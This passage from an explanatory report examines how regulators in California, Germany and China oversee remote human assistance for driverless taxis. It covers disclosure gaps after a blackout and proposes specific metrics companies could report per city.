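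The DMV's reports must include details that the Commission's count lacks: the length of each stop in minutes, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilised at once. The last detail reveals common-cause failures. The simplest improvement would be to require the same details for every stop of two minutes or more.

Police can also issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. These notices could reveal mistakes that neither the car nor its operator recognised. However, the company forwards the notice to the DMV, and the police don't have to send a copy, so the DMV may not find out if one goes missing. According to the Assembly's summary, the notices carry no specified penalty.

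The division of work between the two agencies leaves a gap. On 14 August 2026 the Commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of Northern and Southern California, over a protest from San Diego's public transport agency that cited the blackout. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but received a description of its response teams and procedures, which is weaker evidence than an exercise.

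#### Germany and China

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes but needn't watch it constantly. The Act also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and to enter a minimal risk condition instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. US companies promise that their vehicles reject dangerous advice, whereas Germany won't approve a vehicle that can't do so. The law doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

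China took the opposite approach. Trial guidance from its Ministry of Transport in December 2023 called for at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. By the earlier estimate, Waymo has about 1,590 vehicles in service at an average moment, so under this ratio it would need 530 operators instead of 70. They would be idle most of the time, but in a blackout they could answer more than seven times as many requests. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect and guarantees spare operators, but it doesn't reward a company for vehicles that need less help, and it is useless in a network failure like the one in Wuhan. China has since loosened the rule, which suggests that its regulators also found the ratio too strict for vehicles that were improving.

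### What companies disclose

Regulators and cities can't check whether a company has enough staff without knowing how often its vehicles need human help. Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026, and all seven withheld this figure. His office also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance, so companies set their own requirements for staff.

#### Operator qualifications

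Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. They make up half of its remote assistance staff and hold local driving licences, not US ones. At the other companies, all operators had US licences except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. The senator's office argues that someone who influences a car on US roads should have passed a US driving test, because driving rules differ between countries.

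The concern is reasonable, but a licence is an indirect measure of an operator's ability. Someone who once knew the general rules may still be unable to interpret a confusing scene on a screen in ten seconds. Waymo could settle the question better by testing operators in every centre on the same 500 recorded scenes, including school buses and hand signals, and publishing the error rates. If overseas operators made 10 errors and US operators made 9, where they were licensed would hardly matter, but if overseas operators made 30, the senator would have a much stronger case.

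#### The case for withholding the figures

The companies say their vehicles can perform every driving task safely without remote help. If so, the number of help requests measures convenience more than safety. The senator's report doesn't give the companies' reasons for withholding that number, but Waymo's objections to California's stop counts suggest two reasons, confidentiality and doubt about whether the cars needed the help they received.

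Raw counts of requests for human help can mislead. Suppose company A's cars make 10 requests per 1,000 miles, and 1% of them change what the car does. Company B's cars make one request per 1,000 miles, and half of them change what the car does. A's cars depend on people once every 10,000 miles and B's once every 2,000, but a newspaper comparing the raw counts would call B's cars ten times more independent. Publishing only the raw count could also reward a company for making its cars request help less often, even when they ought to ask for it.

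#### The case for disclosure

Markey's office argues that companies that make bold safety claims owe the public an account of how much their cars rely on people. A more practical argument for disclosure is that a fleet's safety record partly reflects its operators' work. If the fleet doubles and the support centre doesn't, the record may no longer apply. Outsiders can't tell without the company's figures, as San Francisco found after the blackout.

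The weakness of a raw count is a reason to publish better figures alongside it. California's new rules do something similar. They drop the old reports on how often test vehicles' automated driving disengaged, and require data on immobilised vehicles, system failures and total miles instead. For remote assistance, a company could report four figures for each city:

- requests that operators answered, per 1,000 miles
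- the share of answers that changed what the vehicle did
- the share of answers that were wrong, in a random sample checked by outsiders
- the average wait and the longest wait, including the worst hour of the month

None of these figures would reveal how the driving software works. A company with a good reason for secrecy could give them to the regulator in confidence, though cities and emergency services would then have to rely on the regulator's judgement. Even then, the fourth figure should be public, because people stuck behind a waiting car already know part of it.
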